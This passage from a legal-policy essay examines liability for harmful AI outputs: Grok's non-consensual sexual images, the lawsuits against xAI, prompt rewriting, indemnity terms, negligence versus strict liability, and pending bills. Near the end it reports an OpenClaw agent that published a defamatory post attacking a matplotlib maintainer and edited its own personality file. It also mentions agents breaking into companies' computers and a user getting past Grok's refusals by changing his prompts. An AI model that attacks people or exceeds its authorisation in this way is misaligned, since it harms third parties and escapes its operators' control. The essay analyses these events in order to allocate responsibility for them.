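A controller does not have to select each piece of data. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that Google was the controller of personal data in its search results, although other people wrote the pages and users typed in the names. Google had decided to run a search engine and chosen how it would work. The same court went further in *Russmedia* (December 2025), after an unknown person used a Romanian website to post a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. It held that the website's operator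 was a controller along with the advertiser and could not rely on the immunity for hosts. British courts generally still follow *Google Spain*, which was decided before Britain left the EU, but may decide for themselves how much weight to give *Russmedia*.

This test is probably the easiest of the three for a victim to satisfy. A company that designs an image editor, trains it and decides what it may do with photographs has determined much about the means. The purpose is harder to assign, because the company wants customers and the user wants a particular picture.

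### What Grok did in December 2025 and January 2026

Grok has its own account on X and replies in public to people who tag it. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 23 January by a woman using the name Jane Doe, describes a feature that xAI added in December 2025. A user could tag Grok under another person's photograph and request a change, and Grok would alter the photograph and post the result itself. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that image generation, previously limited to subscribers, opened to all X users that month. Users were soon asking Grok to remove women's clothes.

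xAI restricted the feature on 8 January and tightened it again the following week. The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the reporters warned it that those people did not consent.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days around the new year, including some 23,000 that seemed to show children. Many reports cite these figures, including The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). The center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of some 4.6 million images. The estimate for children therefore rests on only about 100 sampled images, and chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. It also depends on guesses about people's ages.

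For the larger figure, the group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and many of those would be lawful if the person had consented or did not exist. The group did not examine the prompts, so it could not tell how many images began as photographs of real people or how many users had asked for what they got. A separate estimate that the Illinois Attorney General has cited, of about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour, covers only one day. At that rate Grok would have made about 1.8 million in eleven days, so the two estimates are of the same order of magnitude.

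Users apparently requested most of the images that caused the outcry, which gives xAI a better case for blaming them than it would have over the Swift clip. But Grok also posted the images from its own account, so a court could find that xAI published them even if users count as their makers.

### How the lawsuits describe xAI's role

American plaintiffs have mostly tried to win without proving that xAI alone made the images. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), the January class action accuses the company of knowing the danger to women and girls and choosing to profit from it. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that represents the Tennessee teenagers, alleges that xAI knowingly designed and marketed a generator that could make sexual images of real children, and licensed it to other companies' apps. These claims concern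 xAI's own decisions and are close to product liability, but Section 230 could still bar them if a court decides that users alone created the images.

Virginia and Oregon avoided the question of who made the images when they each sued SpaceX, X and xAI under consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said the suit was about X users who he believes were "misled by the company's false reassurances" (Attorney General of Virginia, 2026). Any false promises would be the companies' own words, whoever made the pictures, so Section 230 offers little protection against such a claim.

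Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. This second claim is easier to counter by arguing that users did the harm. X's safety team has made that argument, saying that users deliberately got round the safeguards. That may be a good answer to a complaint about particular images, but it does not show that the company's promises were true. Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon for up to $25,000, and the totals will depend on what the courts count as one violation.

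Baltimore had brought a similar consumer protection case in March. New Mexico followed on 1 December with a suit that also names Elon Musk personally. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports an allegation that the companies ignored warnings from their staff.

A Dutch court has gone further than any American one. Offlimits (2026), an organisation that fights online sexual abuse, served a writ on xAI and X in February. In March the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing sexualised images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. xAI had argued that no company could prevent every abuse by malicious users. The order places the burden of preventing such images on xAI, but it came in preliminary proceedings, so it is not a final judgment on who made them.

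### Asato v xAI

The case that deals most directly with authorship is Labour MP Jess Asato's lawsuit against xAI in London. Asato criticised Grok on 6 January 2026 for undressing women, and within days users were prompting it to make sexualised images of her. The results included pictures of her in a bikini and a video, based on a television interview, that her claim describes as showing her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". She sued in June for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, called the case the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is directly liable for what its tool generates.

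Asato's detailed claim, announced in July, names xAI as the controller both for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images Grok published. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), she alleges that the video contained details no user had requested, such as men pulling up her clothing. She also relies on Grok's system prompt, which allegedly told the model that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should assume users had good intentions. The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) adds that, on Asato's own account, the prompt also told the model to refuse help with crime. xAI can cite that instruction as evidence that it did not want illegal images. But making a sexual deepfake of an adult became an offence in Britain only in February, the month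 after users made these images.

xAI's defence, dated 29 October, makes two main arguments. The first is about privacy. xAI says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the chloroform video, and that reasonable people would recognise the others as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. The Court of Appeal held in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that private information can be protected whether it is true or false, which helps her. But that case was about a book that readers might believe, and a picture that everyone recognises as fake may reveal nothing about the person in it. Her lawyers reply, in Computer Weekly, that an image made to look exactly like someone in order to degrade them misuses their private information. Whichever side is right, the argument does not depend on who made the pictures.

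*Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that xAI denies breaching data protection law partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". That is true of most prompts, but *Google Spain* suggests it is not enough, because Google did not determine what people searched for either. xAI decided that Grok would edit photographs of real people and post the results publicly, and it decided what kinds of sexual content Grok would allow. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, which is a decision about how the system should treat people's images.

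Asato says the company's position is also inconsistent. In her account of the defence, xAI admits that it built the model, "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details" and published the results from an account it controls. Published reports of the defence do not quote such an admission, so the court will have to establish what was rewritten and how. If she is right, xAI determined part of what the image model received, even if users typed the original requests.

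She has asked for an order requiring xAI to delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot make more. The order would apply regardless of what users intend. xAI says she is not entitled to it. A judge who granted it would have to decide what happens if one image in a million still gets through.

### Why rewriting the prompt matters

The details that rewriting tools add to a prompt are usually harmless, like the colours in Google's raccoon painting, but under all three tests they weaken the claim that the user made the picture.

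Suppose a user asks for a picture of a politician at the seaside, and the service's rewriting tool adds that her swimsuit has come off. In the terms of *Roommates.com*, the service has contributed what makes the picture unlawful, just as the editor did by deleting "not". If the tool had added only a sunset, the service would have contributed nothing unlawful. Section 230 immunity should therefore depend on which details the system added, not on whether it rewrote the prompt.

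In copyright law, prompt rewriting undermines the comparison with a recording button. Someone who asks for a cheerful cartoon plumber may get Nintendo's Mario because the rewriting tool inserted the name. The user pressed a button, but the image model carried out an instruction the user had never seen. That seems closer to asking a shop employee for a copy of something suitable and letting the employee choose. But the tool is also automatic, so a court that insists on a human choice might conclude that nobody supplied the volition. The Munich court avoided this problem by considering who had built and run the system.

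Data protection lawyers will ask who decided how to process the photograph. A company that rewrites requests does more than supply software, because it intervenes in the processing of each image. The user who wanted a sexual picture may still be a joint controller.

xAI could reply that a rewriting tool only carries out the user's wishes in more detail, as an illustrator fills in the background. The reply is persuasive when the user asked for something unlawful to begin with. A person who requested a video of a sexual assault on Asato can hardly disown it because the system added a gesture. It is much less persuasive when the user asked for a bikini and the system added an assault.

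Rewriting a prompt also produces evidence. An image model always fills in details that the prompt leaves out, but nobody can easily read the calculation that adds them. A rewritten prompt states some of the additions in words. If a service keeps the original prompt, the rewritten one and the image, a court can compare them. The company normally holds these records, so a victim, or a user whom prosecutors accuse of wanting the image, may need a court order to see them.

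### Can the company pass responsibility to the user by contract?

While defending itself against victims' claims, xAI has also argued in court that a user is responsible. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that he opened accounts under false names and used misleading prompts to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. It says that Grok refused at first and that he kept changing the prompts until some worked.

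Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that the complaint begins with a January post in which Musk warned that people who use Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences "as if they upload illegal content". The comparison suits xAI because, under Section 230, a person who uploads a file is plainly its provider and the service only hosts it. But Harwood, unlike someone uploading a picture they already have, could not have got these pictures without Grok.

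Harwood's alleged persistence is still good evidence that he caused the images. Under the National Law Review's analysis of copyright, such deliberate prompting would be treated the same way. But if working hard to defeat the safeguards makes a user the maker, then a user who only typed an innocent request is not the maker, and in those cases the argument works against xAI.

xAI wants Harwood to pay for the lawsuits his victims bring against it. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that the company relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, which is a promise by the user to cover the company's losses. Such a clause is useful only if the company has losses to cover. By invoking it, xAI does not concede that it is liable to the victims, but it is preparing for the possibility.

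Other AI companies have similar terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. Two of the study's four annotators answered the same 59 questions about each set of terms, and one of the four, who had worked with legal terms before, helped resolve disagreements. All six sets made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the rules, and liable for those outputs, particularly to third parties. No provider accepted any liability or explained how a user could control what the model produces.

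This is output-based responsibility by contract, since the terms, as the researchers describe them, don't limit the user's liability to outputs the user wanted. Users can breach the terms by receiving something they never asked for, and may lose their accounts as a result. OpenAI's terms, quoted in the National Law Review, also require business customers to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims "arising out of or relating to" their use of ChatGPT or its outputs. Suppose a recruitment firm asks ChatGPT to summarize an applicant's career and passes on an invented conviction. If the applicant sues OpenAI, the firm may have to pay OpenAI's legal costs as well as its own.

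Pandit and colleagues consider these terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The researchers point out that a user can change the prompt "and hope for the best", while the provider chooses the model, the system prompt and the filters. The study does not establish that a court would strike the terms down. The EU directive on unfair terms also protects only consumers, so the recruitment firm could not rely on it.

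Even a valid clause of this kind binds only the company and its customer, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. The person in the picture usually has not agreed. Taylor Swift, for example, did not accept xAI's terms when Weatherbed pressed "spicy". A victim can therefore sue the company whatever the user has promised, and the company can then try to recover the money from the user. If the user cannot pay, the company bears the loss. Harwood is 67 and facing criminal charges, so xAI may never recover much from him.

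The exception is a victim who is also a customer. Three of the four plaintiffs in the San José class action use X, whose terms require their disputes to be heard in northern Texas courts. xAI says each of them twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about updated terms and then kept using the service. Their lawyers reply that the company has produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later versions. Eric Goldman, the law professor who commented on the *Walters* judgment, told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about such updates and that much depends on how the screen looked.

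xAI has used its terms in the same way against Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who sued in New York over sexual images of herself. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), the company sued her in Texas for breaching its terms by suing elsewhere, and she called this "jurisdictional bullying".

These clauses determine where a victim can sue, not who made the image. They do not apply to the fourth San José plaintiff, since nobody alleges that she ever had an account on X. She says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child.

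## Should companies pay for harmful outputs even when they took care?

A court that treats a company as the maker of an output must still decide whether the company should pay if it was careful. A careful company owes the victim compensation under strict liability but not under negligence.

### Judging systems that have no intentions

Many laws make people liable only if they acted with a certain intention. An AI system has no intentions in the human sense, so a company that replaces a human writer with a chatbot might escape these laws. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts should prevent this by applying objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone actually thought.

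The two Yale law professors propose two ways to do this. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or, instead of requiring proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they could require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care. People who already owe a higher standard of care should owe the same standard when they use AI. For example, a financial adviser who owes clients the highest standard of care should not be able to lower it by using a program to advise those clients.

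Ayres and Balkin do not think the chilling-effect argument justifies protecting a program, because a program is not afraid of being sued. But the company that runs the program may block lawful answers for fear of an expensive lawsuit.

Ayres and Balkin propose a standard close to negligence for both defamation and copyright, which would help some victims but could hurt others. A politician defamed by a chatbot would no longer have to prove what somebody at the company knew. A songwriter could be worse off, because copyright infringement currently requires no fault. Ayres and Balkin would treat an AI company's copying as fair use if the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce infringement, such as filtering out close copies of its training material.

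Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are less willing to abandon intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents persistently pursued goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. These factors could matter for an agent that works around an obstacle, but they help little when the prompt "car accident" produces a sexualised image of a woman, because nothing suggests that the image generator was pursuing a goal.

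### What each rule costs, and whom

Economists usually define reasonable care by comparing costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Suppose an image generator makes 100 million pictures a year, of which 100 are harmful. Each harmful picture does $5,000 of damage to somebody, so the total damage is $500,000. A filter that costs $200,000 would stop 80 per cent of the harmful pictures and prevent $400,000 of damage, so negligence law requires the company to install it. A second filter would stop the remaining 20 harmful pictures, but it would cost $150,000 to prevent $100,000 of damage, so a reasonable company would not install it.

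| Filters installed | Cost of filters | Remaining harm | Total cost | Company's share under negligence | Company's share under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First only | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Both | $350,000 | $0 | $350,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |

In the table, a careless company pays for all the harm. If it paid only for the $400,000 of harm that the first filter would have prevented, installing that filter would still cost less than paying. Under either rule, the company does best with the first filter alone.

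Under negligence, the 20 victims bear the remaining $100,000, because the company took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company compensates them, which adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each picture.

In this example, strict liability spreads the loss, though it doesn't make the company any more careful. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court defended spreading losses this way in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), after a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. He argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, think his reasoning applies to most companies that train or deploy AI. The company in the example can predict that it will harm about 20 people a year, though none of them can predict being harmed.

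Insurance works best when losses are independent, but AI failures often cause many losses at once. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 affected a whole service, and a flaw in a popular model could affect every product built on it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If insurers adopt them widely, one bad update could bankrupt a small company under strict liability, and the people harmed might recover little.

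### Arguments for going further than negligence

In *‘Strict liability’*, an article for The Conversation, Desai argues that strict liability would shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit from AI. Economists also offer arguments about which rule prevents more harm.

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an AI system produces a prohibited picture that nobody asked for, that is nearly always a company, because neither the user nor the victim can foresee the picture. But a blogger can often check a chatbot's accusation before posting it by opening a link, which takes less effort than building any filter. A rule that makes companies pay even when they took care should therefore reduce the company's share when a careless user spreads a false accusation.

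Strict liability also helps victims when evidence of carelessness is hard to find. Walters lost against OpenAI partly because he could not show what a more careful company would have done. Charles (2026), in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One*, warns that when several automated systems contribute to a decision, there may be no record of the evidence a victim needs.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the victims in the example sue, but only half of them can prove that the company should have installed the first filter. Without the filter, the company would pay 30 victims a total of $150,000. The filter costs $200,000, so the company leaves it out. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay all 60 who sue, or $300,000. With the filter, it would pay $60,000 to the 12 remaining victims who sue, for a total of $260,000 including the filter, so it installs the filter.

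Strict liability would also fail if fewer than half the victims sued, because the filter would again cost more than it saved the company. This is a serious weakness with chatbots because people may never learn what a chatbot told somebody else about them, and few would hire a lawyer over $5,000. Class actions help with small claims but not with harms that victims never discover.

A legislature could deal with missing evidence more mildly by making the company prove that it was careful. Ayres and Balkin cite the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a 2023 Senate bill that would have removed the need to prove intent for breaches of securities law but excused anyone who "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. Under a similar rule for harmful pictures, the company would owe nothing if it had a good filter, but would have to explain why if it had none.

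A company can also defend itself against a negligence claim by arguing that nobody could have foreseen how an opaque model would fail. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that accepting this defence would put responsibility in the wrong place. A company can foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the exact failure. OpenAI had measured how often DALL-E 3 produced suggestive pictures, so it could not plausibly have argued that another one was unforeseeable.

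The two rules also differ in how much they lead a company to produce. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that, under negligence, a careful company has no reason to count the remaining harm when it decides how much to do. Suppose a company could earn an extra $25,000 a year by showing users 50 million variations they had not asked for. The first filter would cover these at no extra cost, but ten would still be harmful and cause $50,000 of damage in total. Under negligence, the company would show the variations and keep the $25,000, while ten strangers would bear the $50,000 loss. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that loss, so it would not show them.

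A court could in theory find that offering the variations was itself negligent, but courts seldom ask whether a business should have done less of something it did carefully. Ayres and Balkin want the law to regulate even the choice to use AI, but the negligence rule they favour for defamation is badly suited to regulating that choice.

### Over-blocking and free speech

Critics often object that strict liability would hold back innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be worth building.

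This reply assumes that the company collects most of the benefit. Suppose the company could tighten its filter for free. This would stop ten of the remaining 20 harmful pictures and prevent $50,000 in harm, but it would also block a million lawful pictures, costing users $100,000 in wasted effort and the company $20,000 in lost business. Under strict liability, the company would gain $30,000 by tightening the filter, even though users would lose twice as much as the harm prevented. Under negligence, a court that counted users' losses would not require the change.

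Justice Brennan warned of this chilling effect in *Smith v. California*. A negligence standard reduces it but does not eliminate it, since a company that cannot predict what a jury will consider reasonable may still block too much.

In the United States, over-blocking is a constitutional problem too. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI output, mainly because users have a right to receive information and to create their own speech with technology, as they do with a camera. Ayres and Balkin accept that listeners have rights but argue that these give no more protection than a speaker's rights do. If so, they probably give no less either, and a company that publishes AI answers could claim the same protection as a newspaper.

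Volokh would allow lawsuits where the law already makes an exception to free speech. Defamation is one exception, though the Constitution generally requires at least negligence for liability. Sexual images of people who did not consent are probably another. He thinks a developer should be liable for such images only if it knew people were using its product to make them and failed to take reasonable measures that would not unduly restrict lawful material. Under that rule, xAI would not have owed Swift anything for an image it had no reason to expect.

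The law is less settled when false information physically injures a reader. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability and negligence claims against the publisher, partly for First Amendment reasons. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product. A chatbot is hard to classify on this basis because it is software that produces text.

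### Is a chatbot a product?

A federal judge in Florida partly answered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had used its app for months, died by suicide. The judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the chats. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the judge's reasoning.

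Design and expression are difficult to separate for prohibited content. A missing filter is a design fault, but a plaintiff can explain the fault only by describing the content that the filter should have stopped. Someone in Swift's position would do better to complain that the "spicy" preset did not check for real people than about what the video expressed.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their injury, but they do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The manufacturer generally has a defence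 if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

The directive is therefore more lenient than the strict liability in the worked example. With the first filter in place, only one picture in five million is harmful, and the company could argue that people are not entitled to expect better.

It also leaves out most of the harm that prohibited content causes, including damage to reputation, invasion of privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use for work. Only human beings can claim, so a European business in Wolf River's position could not recover for cancelled contracts. A woman who developed clinical depression after an image generator produced a fake nude of her might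 have a claim, but one who suffered only humiliation would have to rely on privacy or data protection law.

The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the older directive, concerned an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could cite this case if its system gave the same advice. The victim could reply that software has malfunctioned if it invents such advice, whereas a newspaper only prints it.

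Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to fit into either rule. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model running in someone else's cloud and the agent harms another company. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds a commercial product with it can still be liable.

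Exempting the developer from paying is mostly sensible when other people are already running its model, because the developer cannot add a filter to their copies or charge them a tenth of a cent per picture to cover the damage. But only the developer can keep sexual images out of the original training data, and a complete exemption would give it less reason to do so.

### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

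No American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The Trump administration nevertheless wants to rely on lawsuits for much of AI regulation. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. But few precedents establish how careful AI companies must be or how courts should divide responsibility between companies and users.

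The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle part of this question. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or unreasonably dangerous defects. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that victims could win a design claim by showing that a reasonable alternative existed. The design claim is close to negligence, though the claim for unreasonably dangerous defects is stricter.

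Under the legislation described in the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Even then, they could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. This could make the wrong company pay. Shane Jones said Microsoft's safeguards were worse than OpenAI's for the same model. Under this rule, Microsoft might still have been able to leave OpenAI to pay.

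The bill's findings, reproduced on Congress.wiki, describe a framework that works "without implicating expressive speech". Congress cannot settle what the First Amendment protects by declaring it, so courts would still have to distinguish design from expression, as the judge did in *Garcia*.

The draft Trump America AI Act would also give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators included a duty of care in another draft in September.

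The RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. According to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, this protection would not extend to non-professional uses, and doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for how they used AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose organisation advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it, objected that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability.

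In late 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, members of Congress proposed two liability bills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this an "ambitious liability regime" but point out that most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

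Under the draft SAFE AI Act, a developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody intended the result. It is less clear whether the Act would help victims of prohibited content. Breaking into a company's computers is plainly an action against a third party, but a court might not say the same of a false sentence that a chatbot shows to one user.

Advocates of strict liability have mostly been concerned with disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) proposes it only for catastrophic harm. Developers who release a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions. The bill would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses, as xAI's indemnity clause requires Harwood to do. It would not help a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of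 a crime, although the economic arguments for strict liability apply to many small harms as well as to one enormous one.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the manufacturer of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was enough. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, was among those who saw gaps in the law.

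The 2022 proposal would have helped victims prove negligence by giving them access to evidence and by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the output. Reviving it would not introduce strict liability. But it covered harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, including privacy violations, so it would have done more for many victims of prohibited content than the stricter directive does.

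### Whom jurors blame

Under any fault-based rule, a jury may have to divide the blame among several parties. Some jurors blame the AI system itself, which cannot pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors.

Each participant judged two of four scenarios, including one in which an AI system leaked an author's confidential manuscript. In the first phase, they divided fault by percentage among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they divided it again after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. In the third, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into money, and they revised their answers while a calculator showed the sums.

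Among the 190 participants who passed the checks in both scenarios, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once, most often in the manuscript scenario.

Three participants initially assigned 10 per cent of the blame for the manuscript to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. When they could no longer blame the AI system, one participant gave its whole share to the deployer. Another raised the other three shares roughly in proportion, to 12 for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user. The third lowered the deployer's share to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced damages by the victim's share of fault, the third participant's revision would cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000.

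The researchers measured this "blame leakage" in two ways. The first counted any of the AI system's blame that moved to the victim or the user, on the view that the deployer should inherit all of it, as an employer answers for an employee. By that measure, blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73 per cent), including those from people who merely scaled up their earlier percentages. The second counted only blame beyond what proportional scaling would give the victim or the user, and by that measure blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). The lower figure is better evidence that victims and users are worse off once jurors cannot blame the machine. However, some of these people may simply have changed their minds, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still available to blame.

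Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures should make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. The victim could then collect the full award from any one of them, usually the deployer, which tends to have more money. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it only to the victim, as they did in 23 of the 97 answers.

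The experiment suggests that few jurors would abuse such a rule by inventing a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. After participants learned of a rule with a threshold that changed who paid, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned of no such rule. Some who crossed it gave new arguments about the facts and did not mention the money. Across all the rules combined, the researchers found a shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour, although no real money was at stake.

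Joint and several liability still requires somebody to have been at fault. The company in the worked example took reasonable care by installing the first filter, so under this proposal it would owe nothing to its 20 remaining victims. Strict liability would compensate them, though in many American states a jury could reduce their awards if it found them partly to blame for the harm.

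## Who answers when an agent acts without being told to?

Blame is harder to divide when an AI agent causes harm. An agent may take hundreds of steps between the user's instruction and the result, and the user may see none of them. In 2026 agents attacked a volunteer programmer's reputation and broke into several organisations' computers, and as far as anyone has shown, nobody had told them to.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

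Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun offered the project a small change meant to speed up its code. An agent ran the account using OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work through online accounts with little supervision. Shambaugh turned it down. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners.

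The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, and it linked to the post in the project's public discussion, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted at the time. The post also contained factual errors. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, the operator apologised and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) preserves a later post by Shambaugh that reproduces much of the operator's statement. The operator admitted telling the agent to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes and blog frequently about its work. Most later messages to the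 agent were only a few words long, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported that people disliked the post, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and has not explained why.

The agent also had standing instructions in a "soul" document, a file that describes its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

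Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without the operator's instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. His estimates rest partly on the account of an anonymous person who had a reason to play down their role.

### Tests that reached real companies

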